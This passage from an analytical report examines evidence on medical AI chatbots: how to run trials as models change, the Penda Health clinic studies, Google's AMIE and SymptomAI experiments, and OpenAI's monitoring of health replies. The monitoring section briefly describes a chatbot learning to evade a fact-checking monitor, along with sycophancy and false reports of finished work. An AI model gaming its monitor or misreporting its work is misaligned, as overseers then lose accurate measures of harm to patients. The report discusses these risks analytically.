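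The rule also assumes that researchers would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for harm. If researchers followed up a chatbot trial by emailing participants a questionnaire, they would get no reply from those who had died and could miss the deaths.

### A new model before the results

A randomised trial often takes several years from design to publication, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026). The model may be obsolete by then, and it can change while keeping the same name. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) notes that "GPT-4" covered several versions, and that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which evaluates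 a system that matches patients to trials, recommends also treating a substantial change to the instructions or the search component as a new version, and testing it again before clinical use.

One option is to lock the version for the whole trial. This gives the clearest answer, but the company may have withdrawn that version by the time the results are published. Participants in the chatbot group would also have an older model than everyone else, and some would switch to the new one. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, object that even a locked model isn't a fixed treatment, since the users and the way they use it keep changing. They would let the system learn during the trial and judge it as a whole by results such as patient outcomes. But they accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in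 high-risk uses and in autonomous systems with no human involved. A consumer chatbot is close to that exception, because it has a human user but no clinician.

A platform trial runs under one protocol, adding each new version as a new group and dropping older ones. Fosset and colleagues favour this design for AI that predicts patients' risks, though they think language models need further methods. A platform trial tests each version directly, but each needs thousands of its own participants. If a version lasted two months, the trial would have to enrol about 290 people a day in that group to reach 17,300. Researchers also have to compare each version's participants with people who joined the GP group during the same months, because otherwise a bad flu season could make a new version look dangerous.

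Researchers can instead write the permitted updates into the protocol. Fosset and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and becomes unreliable for patients over 70. The team switches off its alerts for that group, adjusts the model, runs the new version silently for seven days and then restores the alerts. The FDA's predetermined change control plan similarly lets a medical device manufacturer set out changes in advance. Planning updates in advance suits small corrections better than a new underlying model. The trial's main result is also an average over versions, which can hide a bad one. If one version had a complication rate of 2.2%, its replacement had a rate of 1.0%, and each handled half the patients, the average would be 1.6%. The chatbot would appear to beat GPs with a rate of 2.0%, although its first version was worse.

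The cheapest option is a bridging test, which compares the old and new versions on the same cases and applies the old version's trial result to the new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* made this comparison for the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. These results are reassuring about accuracy, but they don't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

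*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger bridge between versions of a model, in which a new trial reuses patients from an earlier one if both versions would have made the same recommendation for them. In the paper's simulation, a model selects women at high risk of breast cancer for an extra MRI scan. Without reuse, a new trial would need 20,392 women. The older model had also flagged 46.6% of the women whom the new one flagged, so researchers could reuse 9,503 records, recruit about 10,900 women and save $2.85 million on scans. With an older model that predicted breast density instead of cancer, the overlap was only 2.5%.

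This works only if the patients, the care and the way outcomes are measured have stayed the same, and if staff follow both models equally. It is poorly suited to chatbots, because two versions may both recommend going to hospital but one may persuade more people to go. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) takes account of users' trust and uses the old trial's data to calculate limits on a new version's effect. Those limits could be too far apart to be useful if the versions often disagree.

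For a consumer chatbot, a bridging test seems reasonable after a minor update, and a platform trial after a change of underlying model. In both cases, researchers should keep comparing new versions with doctors, not just with the previous version. If each version could be 0.4 percentage points worse than the last and still pass, three updates could raise the complication rate from 2.0% to 3.2%.

### What a trial report should include

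Most medical journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow a checklist called CONSORT. The current version, in the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30 items. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) added 14 items for AI to the previous version. Under their extension, CONSORT-AI, researchers should report which version of the AI they used, whether it changed during the trial, what skills its users needed, how its output affected decisions and what errors it made. The extension doesn't cover systems that keep learning, because there were no tangible examples in health care in 2020.

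*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials and found that only 3 of the 52 journals involved explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI. The typical trial still met 90% of the guideline's items, but many trials did not state which version of the AI they tested. For generative AI, Ko and colleagues found full version details in only 17 of 74 reports, though their scoring was strict. A report also had to make clear, for example, whether the version had changed.

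None of the reports fully described how the researchers handled poor or missing input. Ko and colleagues partly blame the checklist. It suits scans, which can have a minimum resolution, but a chatbot's user writes the input during the trial. If a man with chest pain doesn't mention that he is sweating, the omission could count as poor input or as normal use.

Reporting was weakest for tools used by laypeople. Only 6 of the 38 reports on these tools explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions, compared with all 23 reports on tools for clinicians. Ko and colleagues want future reports to specify the exact model, the date, whether people used the website or an API, the developer's standing instructions and the setting that controls randomness. They cite a simulation in which GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at the lowest randomness setting and 89.4% at a higher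 one.

### Enough users, too few outcomes

A trial would need about seven million people in total to detect a fall in missed emergencies from 1.0 to 0.8 per 10,000. A hospital network recruiting 50 people a day would need nearly 390 years to enrol them. OpenAI would need to enrol about 2.3% of the people who ask ChatGPT about health in a single week.

The hospital network, however, would know which of its patients were later diagnosed with a heart attack. OpenAI usually wouldn't, because that diagnosis is in the records of whichever hospital admitted the user. Rosenthal and colleagues consider patient outcomes the most important measure of a medical AI and possibly the hardest to collect, even for health systems, which keep the records. Some users have connected their hospital records to ChatGPT, but they may differ from those who haven't. To count missed emergencies properly, OpenAI would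 need to get participants' permission, before the trial began, to check their hospital and death records.

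## What have studies in real clinics found?

The most informative results from real clinics so far come from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Researchers there have run two studies comparing clinicians with and without the same AI tool. The first mainly compared the quality of the clinicians' notes, and the second compared what happened to their patients.

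Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. The tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's work during the visit. Whenever the officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a comment. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the officer can open the comment or ignore it. Red means a possible danger, and triggers a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on. The officer makes every decision, and the patient doesn't see the AI's comments.

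### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first comparison. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50% with it and 57% without it.

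These rates are high partly because the panel was strict, recording failings that ranged from the wrong drug to missing advice about follow-up. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller, so it doesn't explain the improvement. The panel also saw only the notes, which is a bigger problem. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and someone who had always asked the right questions but now wrote down the answers would have seemed to give better care. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

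Penda had to work to get clinicians to use the advice. At first, clinicians who saw the alerts left red ones unresolved about as often as the other group, for whom the software ran silently. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, against 40% in the other group. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Better notes also took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

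Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but more than 60% didn't answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those prescribed inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

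Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat whose clinician didn't have the tool. The software was running in the background and had produced several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. The other was an infant in the AI group whose case came early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

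### No clear change in patients' health

The second comparison was a full clinical trial with a health endpoint. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but did not help design or analyze the trial.

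The endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

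The table gives adjusted odds ratios. A value below 1 means the result was less common with the tool, and an interval that includes 1 means there may be no difference.

| Result | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
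| Better rating for the recorded diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 leans in its favour. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often in some clinics than in others, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the effect of the tool.

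Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The odds ratio gives a similar range, from about 9 fewer to 2 more. The trial is therefore consistent with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit, or a very small harm. But the limit on harm depends on the statistical adjustment. A rough calculation from the unadjusted counts gives a range from 4 fewer failures per 1,000 to 7 more.

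The trial provides much less evidence about rare, serious harm. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went into hospital, and the interval for the tool's effect ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds of these outcomes to almost a doubling. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The paper describes the tool as safe in its abstract, but these numbers better support the caution in its discussion that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

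### How both results can be true

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found better notes, but neither found a clear change in how patients fared. Care that looks better in the notes can easily make no difference to patients over the next two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that get better by themselves. A child with a cold, for example, will usually recover even if the clinician chooses the wrong drug.

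Combined figures from the two studies suggest that the effect on patients might be small. If 570 of every 1,000 patients experience a treatment error and 20 have a treatment failure, only about one error in 28 would lead to a failure, even if errors caused all 20 failures. At that rate, a tool that prevented 70 typical errors would prevent about 2.5 failures.

The trial could not have detected such a small change, because its researchers designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer failures per 1,000. Detecting 2.5 fewer per 1,000 would take about 138,000 patients, based on the usual sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gives almost the same number, 139,000, in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against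 it.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to know how it would work in routine care. More pressure to follow the advice might have produced a larger effect, as it seems to have done in the earlier study.

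Some of the improvement in the notes may not have changed the care patients received. The software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a treatment plan could earn a better rating even if the clinician did little differently. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the other group received antibiotics, which is no clear difference. The tool did seem to lead clinicians to prescribe cheaper antibiotics. Spending on them fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

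Finally, the endpoint could miss some of the most valuable help. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up, the visit might well have counted as a success on day 14.

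### Where the report of harmful advice comes from

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models aren't yet safe enough to triage patients without a clinician. Part of its evidence is a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which 7.8% of encounters contained actively harmful recommendations. The paper it cites for this is *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which is different from the trial paper, although the teams overlap and the trial also took place in 16 clinics.

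That paper is about an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open by pressing a button. The study was a review of existing records, although Sivanathan and colleagues call it prospective. Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used the tool. They judged that 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations, including 37 that raised a major safety concern. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 67 cases. Follow-up found that no patient came to harm as a result.

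As context for the 7.8% figure, the reviewers had safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes in 37% of visits, and the tool fully or partly removed the risk in 118 of these visits. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. A later audit of these cases found that many were matters of judgement, and that in most the AI had failed to challenge a mistake already in the notes. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were safer with or without the tool.

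More troubling, Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The difference may partly reflect what the reviewers counted as adopting advice. If the AI endorsed a wrong drug the clinician had already chosen, the clinician could "adopt" the advice by changing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually required a change.

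### Why the Penda results don't carry over to chatbots at home

AI Consult advised clinicians, so its benefits and safety record at Penda don't transfer directly to a consumer chatbot. The AI worked from notes by someone who had examined the patient and taken their temperature and pulse. The trial also compared clinicians with and without AI, so it can't show how either group would compare with an AI on its own. It excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival.

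A chatbot could do worse without a clinician, because clinicians in the 2024 review rejected 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations and a patient at home would probably recognise fewer of them. But a chatbot could do more good than AI Consult did, because everyone in the trial was already seeing a trained clinician, which limited how much the AI could add.

### Google's chatbot in a Boston clinic

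Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is closer to a consumer product because patients type to it themselves. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers posted the study in March, and *The Lancet* published it in October, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

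One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat live through screen-sharing and was instructed to stop it if the patient was in danger, was very distressed or asked to end it, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm.

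Supervisors didn't have to stop any chats, but they did make remarks to three patients. They asked one about symptoms to rule out an emergency, told another when to seek emergency care, and with the third corrected AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Even three matter for a consumer product, because a user at home has no supervisor to add a missing warning.

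Ninety-eight patients went on to see the doctor. Eight weeks later, the researchers used the patients' records to determine each final diagnosis. AMIE listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, among its first seven suggestions for 88 patients (90%), and put it first for 55 (56%). A list of seven is useful to a doctor who can investigate further, but it may be much less useful to a patient, since the participants in the Oxford experiment were poor at picking the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions.

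Physicians who didn't know the source of each answer rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the doctors' overall. They found no significant difference in the safety or appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had some large advantages, since they could examine the patient, read the medical record, and use the transcript the researchers had sent them, which included AMIE's suggested diagnoses. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with doctors who could use AMIE's work.

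The transcript also makes the 90% figure harder to interpret. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the doctor's judgement. If a doctor read AMIE's suggestion of a sinus infection and agreed, AMIE could be counted as correct even if both were wrong. But AMIE's accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test, so such agreement can explain only part of the result.

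### What 100 patients cannot show

By the rule of three, having no safety stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 stops per 100 chats. If AMIE made a dangerous mistake in one chat in 1,000, 100 chats would have a 90% chance of including none.

The study also left out most of the patients who could have revealed such a mistake. Clinic staff had already decided that no participant needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. They also knew that a physician was watching. Nobody in the study turned out to have an emergency, so it could not test whether AMIE recognises one when someone describes it from home.

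Halfway through the study, the researchers switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so only about 50 patients used each version. The study also had no comparison group, so its results can't show how well AMIE works compared with ordinary care, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. The same limitation applies to the claim about relationships in the title of Google's October post. Patients and doctors spoke well of AMIE in interviews, but the researchers didn't follow similar patients who saw a doctor without it.

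### Trials in which patients use the AI

Randomised trials with real patients are still rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review that found only 19 prospective randomised trials using real-world data among 4,609 studies of language models in medicine published up to late 2025.

More studies have appeared in 2026. The Penda trial's report cites two, one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care and one of a primary care chatbot designed with a local community. Brodeur and colleagues also describe research in which patients gave their history to a language model before seeing a specialist. Consultations became more efficient, and patients felt their care was better coordinated. These are real benefits, but they aren't evidence that patients' health improved.

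Another study gave an AI more independence but did not randomise patients. Sivanathan and colleagues reported that the AI's diagnoses agreed with those of clinicians in 96.3% of the 1,094 telemedicine visits in which the AI passed a confidence threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest. The study left out patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis. A threshold like this could be useful in practice if the AI passed the uncertain cases to a doctor, but the percentages measure only agreement with clinicians.

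In November, Apple and OpenEvidence launched a study of health conversations with consumers. It will examine, among other things, what makes people trust a health AI and how good its answers are, according to *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

The most informative trial could be Google's study with Included Health, an American company that provides care by phone and video. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the study in February, subject to ethics approval. The researchers will recruit consenting patients from across the United States and randomly assign them to compare care involving the AI with standard clinical practice, giving the study the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. The study had begun by 17 June, according to *New research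 shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026), but no results appear to have come out since.

Google's announcement doesn't give the number of patients, the main endpoint or how much a clinician will supervise the AI, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the trial will be large enough to detect a difference in patients' health.

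## What can companies learn from the people already using their products?

Google has to recruit patients for its trial with Included Health, but the companies that run chatbots already have billions of real health conversations. They know what people asked and what the chatbot replied, but rarely what those people did next or whether they got better.

### A 71% fall in flagged errors

OpenAI runs automated monitors on live health conversations to flag possible factual errors. In June 2026, it reported that the share of health replies with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. This measure covers the questions people really ask, unlike a benchmark.

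OpenAI published how far the share fell, but not the share itself. Suppose ChatGPT sends a billion health replies a week. If the monitors used to flag 20% of them, they would now flag 5.8%, or 58 million replies a week. If they used to flag 1%, they would now flag 0.29%, or 2.9 million. The closest published baseline is an August 2025 chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which shows at least one major error in 20.6% of replies from GPT-4o and 11.6% from the main GPT-5 model. Those replies covered all subjects, not just health, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

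An exact count of errors wouldn't show how many people were harmed, because it would give trivial mistakes the same weight as dangerous ones. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found errors in chatbot answers about amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb. These included errors about the use of stirrups and about how much bleeding is normal afterwards.

A reply can also be dangerous without containing a false statement. If the 58-year-old man with chest pain doesn't mention that he is sweating, the chatbot might give him an accurate account of reflux, and a monitor that checks facts wouldn't flag it.

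### What can move the figure

OpenAI hasn't described its health monitors in detail, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar check. A language model with web access picks out the factual claims in a reply and looks for errors. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to spot more real errors than the people did, so its accuracy may be higher than 75%.

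Cecil and Freedman also had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and had GPT-5 do the same. Medical experts or professional fact-checkers then reviewed the passages on which the first readers or GPT-5 had disagreed. A single human reader had found only about 20% of the confirmed errors. GPT-5 had found 71% of the errors confirmed by medical experts and 80% of those confirmed by fact-checkers, and about 90% of its flags were correct. These figures overstate GPT-5's performance, because most errors that both it and the readers missed never reached the reviewers. The reviewers were also fallible, since two fact-checkers who reviewed the same passage disagreed a third of the time.

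Other AI judges do much worse. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) compared an AI judge with two human reviewers on 100 answers about public health. On factual consistency, the judge agreed with the reviewers hardly more often than would be expected by chance.

A monitor with a constant error rate can still show a trend, but the monitor's error rate may change when the chatbot does. Suppose 10% of replies contain an error and the monitor catches 75% of them, so it flags 7.5% of replies. A new model makes errors in only 5.5% of replies, but they are subtler and the monitor catches 40% of them, so it flags 2.2%. The flagged share falls by 71%, but the true error rate falls by only 45%. If the monitor also flags one correct reply in 20, however, these false alarms will continue however good the chatbot becomes, and the flagged share will fall by less than the true error rate.

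Subtler errors are a particular risk if a company trains its chatbot on the monitor's scores, because the chatbot may learn to avoid whatever the monitor flags. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on automated scores for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. The company hasn't said whether it does the same with its health monitors.

Longer replies are also more likely to contain an error. If 3% of claims are wrong, a reply with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing an error, and a reply with five has a 14% chance. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model on 5 May, in the middle of the two months, and described its answers as tighter. But shorter replies probably don't explain the fall in health, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that the new model's replies on HealthBench were about 11% longer than the old model's.

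The mix of questions may also have changed. Suppose the monitors flag 20% of replies about drug doses and 2% of replies about exercise. If dose questions fell from half of the total to a quarter, the flagged share would fall from 11% to 6.5% without any improvement in the model. A shift that large is unlikely in two months, but a smaller one could contribute to the drop.

A company can rule out this explanation by replaying old conversations with the new model. OpenAI did this in its safety report on a later model, GPT-5.6, for problems such as fabricated facts and false reports of finished work. It gave the results as rates per 100,000, which are much more useful than a percentage fall. When OpenAI tried the method on a model already in use, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

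The improvement is probably real. OpenAI found that the new default model made 52.5% fewer false claims than the old one on a fixed set of difficult questions about medicine, law and finance, where a change in users can't affect the result. This is good evidence that the new model makes fewer factual errors, but it doesn't show how many people made better decisions as a result.

### Five versions of a symptom checker

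Google has also asked users what a clinician later told them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The experiment enrolled 40,000 Americans, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation about their symptoms with one of five AI agents, chosen at random.

All five agents used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions. One let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Another asked a fixed set of questions that doctors learn in training, such as when the pain began and what makes it worse. A third asked the same questions but could skip any that didn't apply. The last two chose their own questions, and one listed possible diagnoses after every message while the other listed them only at the end.

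Participants could report a clinician's diagnosis straight after the conversation, and those who hadn't seen a clinician received a reminder two weeks later. Of the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis, three family physicians examined 517 cases. Two of the physicians read each conversation with the AI's suggestions removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third ranked their two lists and the AI's without knowing who had written which. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), a summary on Google's research site, reports that the AI's list came first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

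The third physician then learned the reported diagnosis and looked for it in each list. The AI alone had listed it in about 2.6 times as many cases as the physician alone had.

The physicians were at a disadvantage because they had to work from an interview the AI had conducted and couldn't ask their own questions or look anything up. The result therefore shows that the AI interpreted its own interviews better than the physicians did, not that it was better at diagnosing patients.

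A more useful finding, supported by the random assignment, is that the four agents that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. A response counted as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among the AI's first five. This fits the Oxford experiment, in which participants often left out symptoms the chatbot needed. A fact-checking monitor would not detect this improvement, because a chatbot that asks too few questions may still make only true statements.

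All of these results depend on what participants reported. Nobody checked the diagnoses against medical records, and some people may have misremembered them. Participants had also seen the AI's list, so they might have suggested one of its diagnoses to their doctor. Some had lived with an illness for years and could describe it in a doctor's terms. Breda and colleagues also left out conversations that a Gemini model classified as too uninformative for any diagnosis, although a chatbot might do the most harm in those conversations.

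The two-week reminder included a request for a diagnosis but no questions about whether the person had recovered, gone to hospital or delayed care because of the AI. The study therefore can't show whether any of the five agents improved anyone's health.

### From 5,960 people to 59

The other large experiment in a Google app, published in October 2026, tested ways for AI to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* randomly assigned 5,960 adults to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions of an agent that led them through preparation step by step. The agent asked about the visit, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. The chatbot and both versions of the agent used the same model, and no group went without AI.

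The main endpoint was how people felt straight after the conversation. Among survey respondents, 73.8% of those who used the structured agent felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading also rated the structured agent's help as comprehensive more often (67.2% compared with 50.6%), but they found no significant difference in safety.

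Two weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had seen a clinician and how the visit had gone. Among those who had, 36 of 46 people in the structured group (78.3%) and 9 of only 13 in the ordinary group (69.2%) said the visit matched what the AI had led them to expect. The researchers didn't ask about their health.

Both Google studies lost most of their participants along the way.

| SymptomAI | Number | Visit preparation | Number |
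|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 40,000 | Randomly assigned | 5,960 |
| Completed a conversation | 13,917 | Had a relevant conversation | 802 |
| Reported a clinician's diagnosis | 1,228 | First surveys returned | 460 |
| Examined by the physicians | 517 | Two-week surveys returned | 95 |
| | | Reported a visit | 59 |

When people drop out, selection can bias the results: those who remain may differ from those who left in a way that affects the outcome. Losing people at random would only make the results less precise. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* acknowledges one form of selection, survivorship bias. Clinicians rated only completed sessions, and 42% of the conversations ended early. If some people gave up because the AI kept repeating its questions, the clinicians never read those conversations.

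Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but it couldn't prevent later differences. Among the conversations in the final analysis, 35.2% of those with the structured agent were about seeing a specialist, compared with 22.7% of those with the ordinary chatbot.

Breda and colleagues argue that selection bias wasn't a serious problem in their study, because participants who reported a diagnosis closely resembled the rest in age, sex, weight and type of illness. This is reassuring, but for most participants the only diagnosis available for the comparison was the AI's own. The comparison also can't show whether people were more likely to report back when the AI had been right.

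### Satisfied users and silent ones

Satisfaction and repeat use can be misleading, and companies have far more data on them than on users' health. In the visit-preparation study, none of the participants' ratings correlated significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. A user who can see that a reply is clear and kind usually can't tell whether it left out a serious illness.

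Data from repeat users can also have survivorship bias. Suppose 900 people receive good advice and 100 receive bad advice. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second use the chatbot again, 740 people return, and only 20 of them received bad advice the first time. A company that studied only its regular users would conclude that bad advice affects 3% of people instead of 10%. Repeat use doesn't always mean the advice was good, either, because some people ask again when the first advice didn't work.

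Recovery is an even weaker sign of success, because many users, like many of Penda's patients, would have got better anyway. People also tend to ask for advice when they feel worst. Breda and colleagues had Fitbit data from participants, including 1,546 people whose symptoms the AI attributed to a respiratory infection. The extra time these people spent awake at night peaked at about the day of the conversation. Most of them would probably have slept better a week later whatever the AI had told them, and some would have credited the AI with the improvement.

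Suppose 1,000 people with a cough consult a chatbot, and 900 would recover within two weeks anyway. Even if the advice has no effect, the company can collect 900 true stories of people who followed it and got better. It will collect far fewer stories of harm, because the people worst affected can't report it and others don't know they were harmed. A woman diagnosed with cancer in the autumn may not remember that a chatbot called her symptoms harmless in the spring, and nobody can tell her whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

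### Turning a release into an experiment

A company can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning what each person gets and then finding out what happened to everyone, including people who stop using the product.

The simplest design is to assign versions at random. OpenAI already does this. Before releasing GPT-5's main model, it compared the model with GPT-4o in live tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. Because both models were in use at the same time, a change in what users asked couldn't explain the difference. The same design could compare two versions by how many users reached hospital in time. Each person would have to keep the same version throughout the study, since an outcome weeks later can't be attributed to one message. The result would show which version was better, but not whether either was better than a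 doctor or no chatbot at all.

When a company releases a product in stages, researchers can compare people who have it with people who don't have it yet. Companies often release products this way, but rarely in a random order. Microsoft began Copilot Health with a waiting list, and people who join a waiting list for a health product may be sicker or more interested in technology than people who don't. If the company instead randomly chose 20 of 40 regions to get the product in March and gave it to the other 20 in June, researchers could compare hospital admissions in the two groups during April and May.

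This design needs only regional totals, not individual records, but the totals dilute the effect. If one in 20 people admitted as emergencies would have asked the chatbot first, and it prevented a tenth of those admissions, the regional total would fall by only 0.5%. Ordinary variation between regions could easily hide a drop that small. The design also works only for a new product, because most people can already use a general chatbot.

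Follow-up questions are easy to send, but the company has to decide in advance whom to ask and when, and it has to count the people who don't answer. Suppose it writes to 1,000 users two weeks after they describe a symptom. Of the 300 who reply, 6 have been to hospital, which is 2%. The true figure for all 1,000 could be from 0.6%, if none of the 700 who didn't reply went, to 70.6%, if all of them did. The upper figure is implausible, but the replies alone can't rule out 4%. Researchers could narrow the range by choosing 100 of the users who didn't reply at random and trying hard to reach them by phone.

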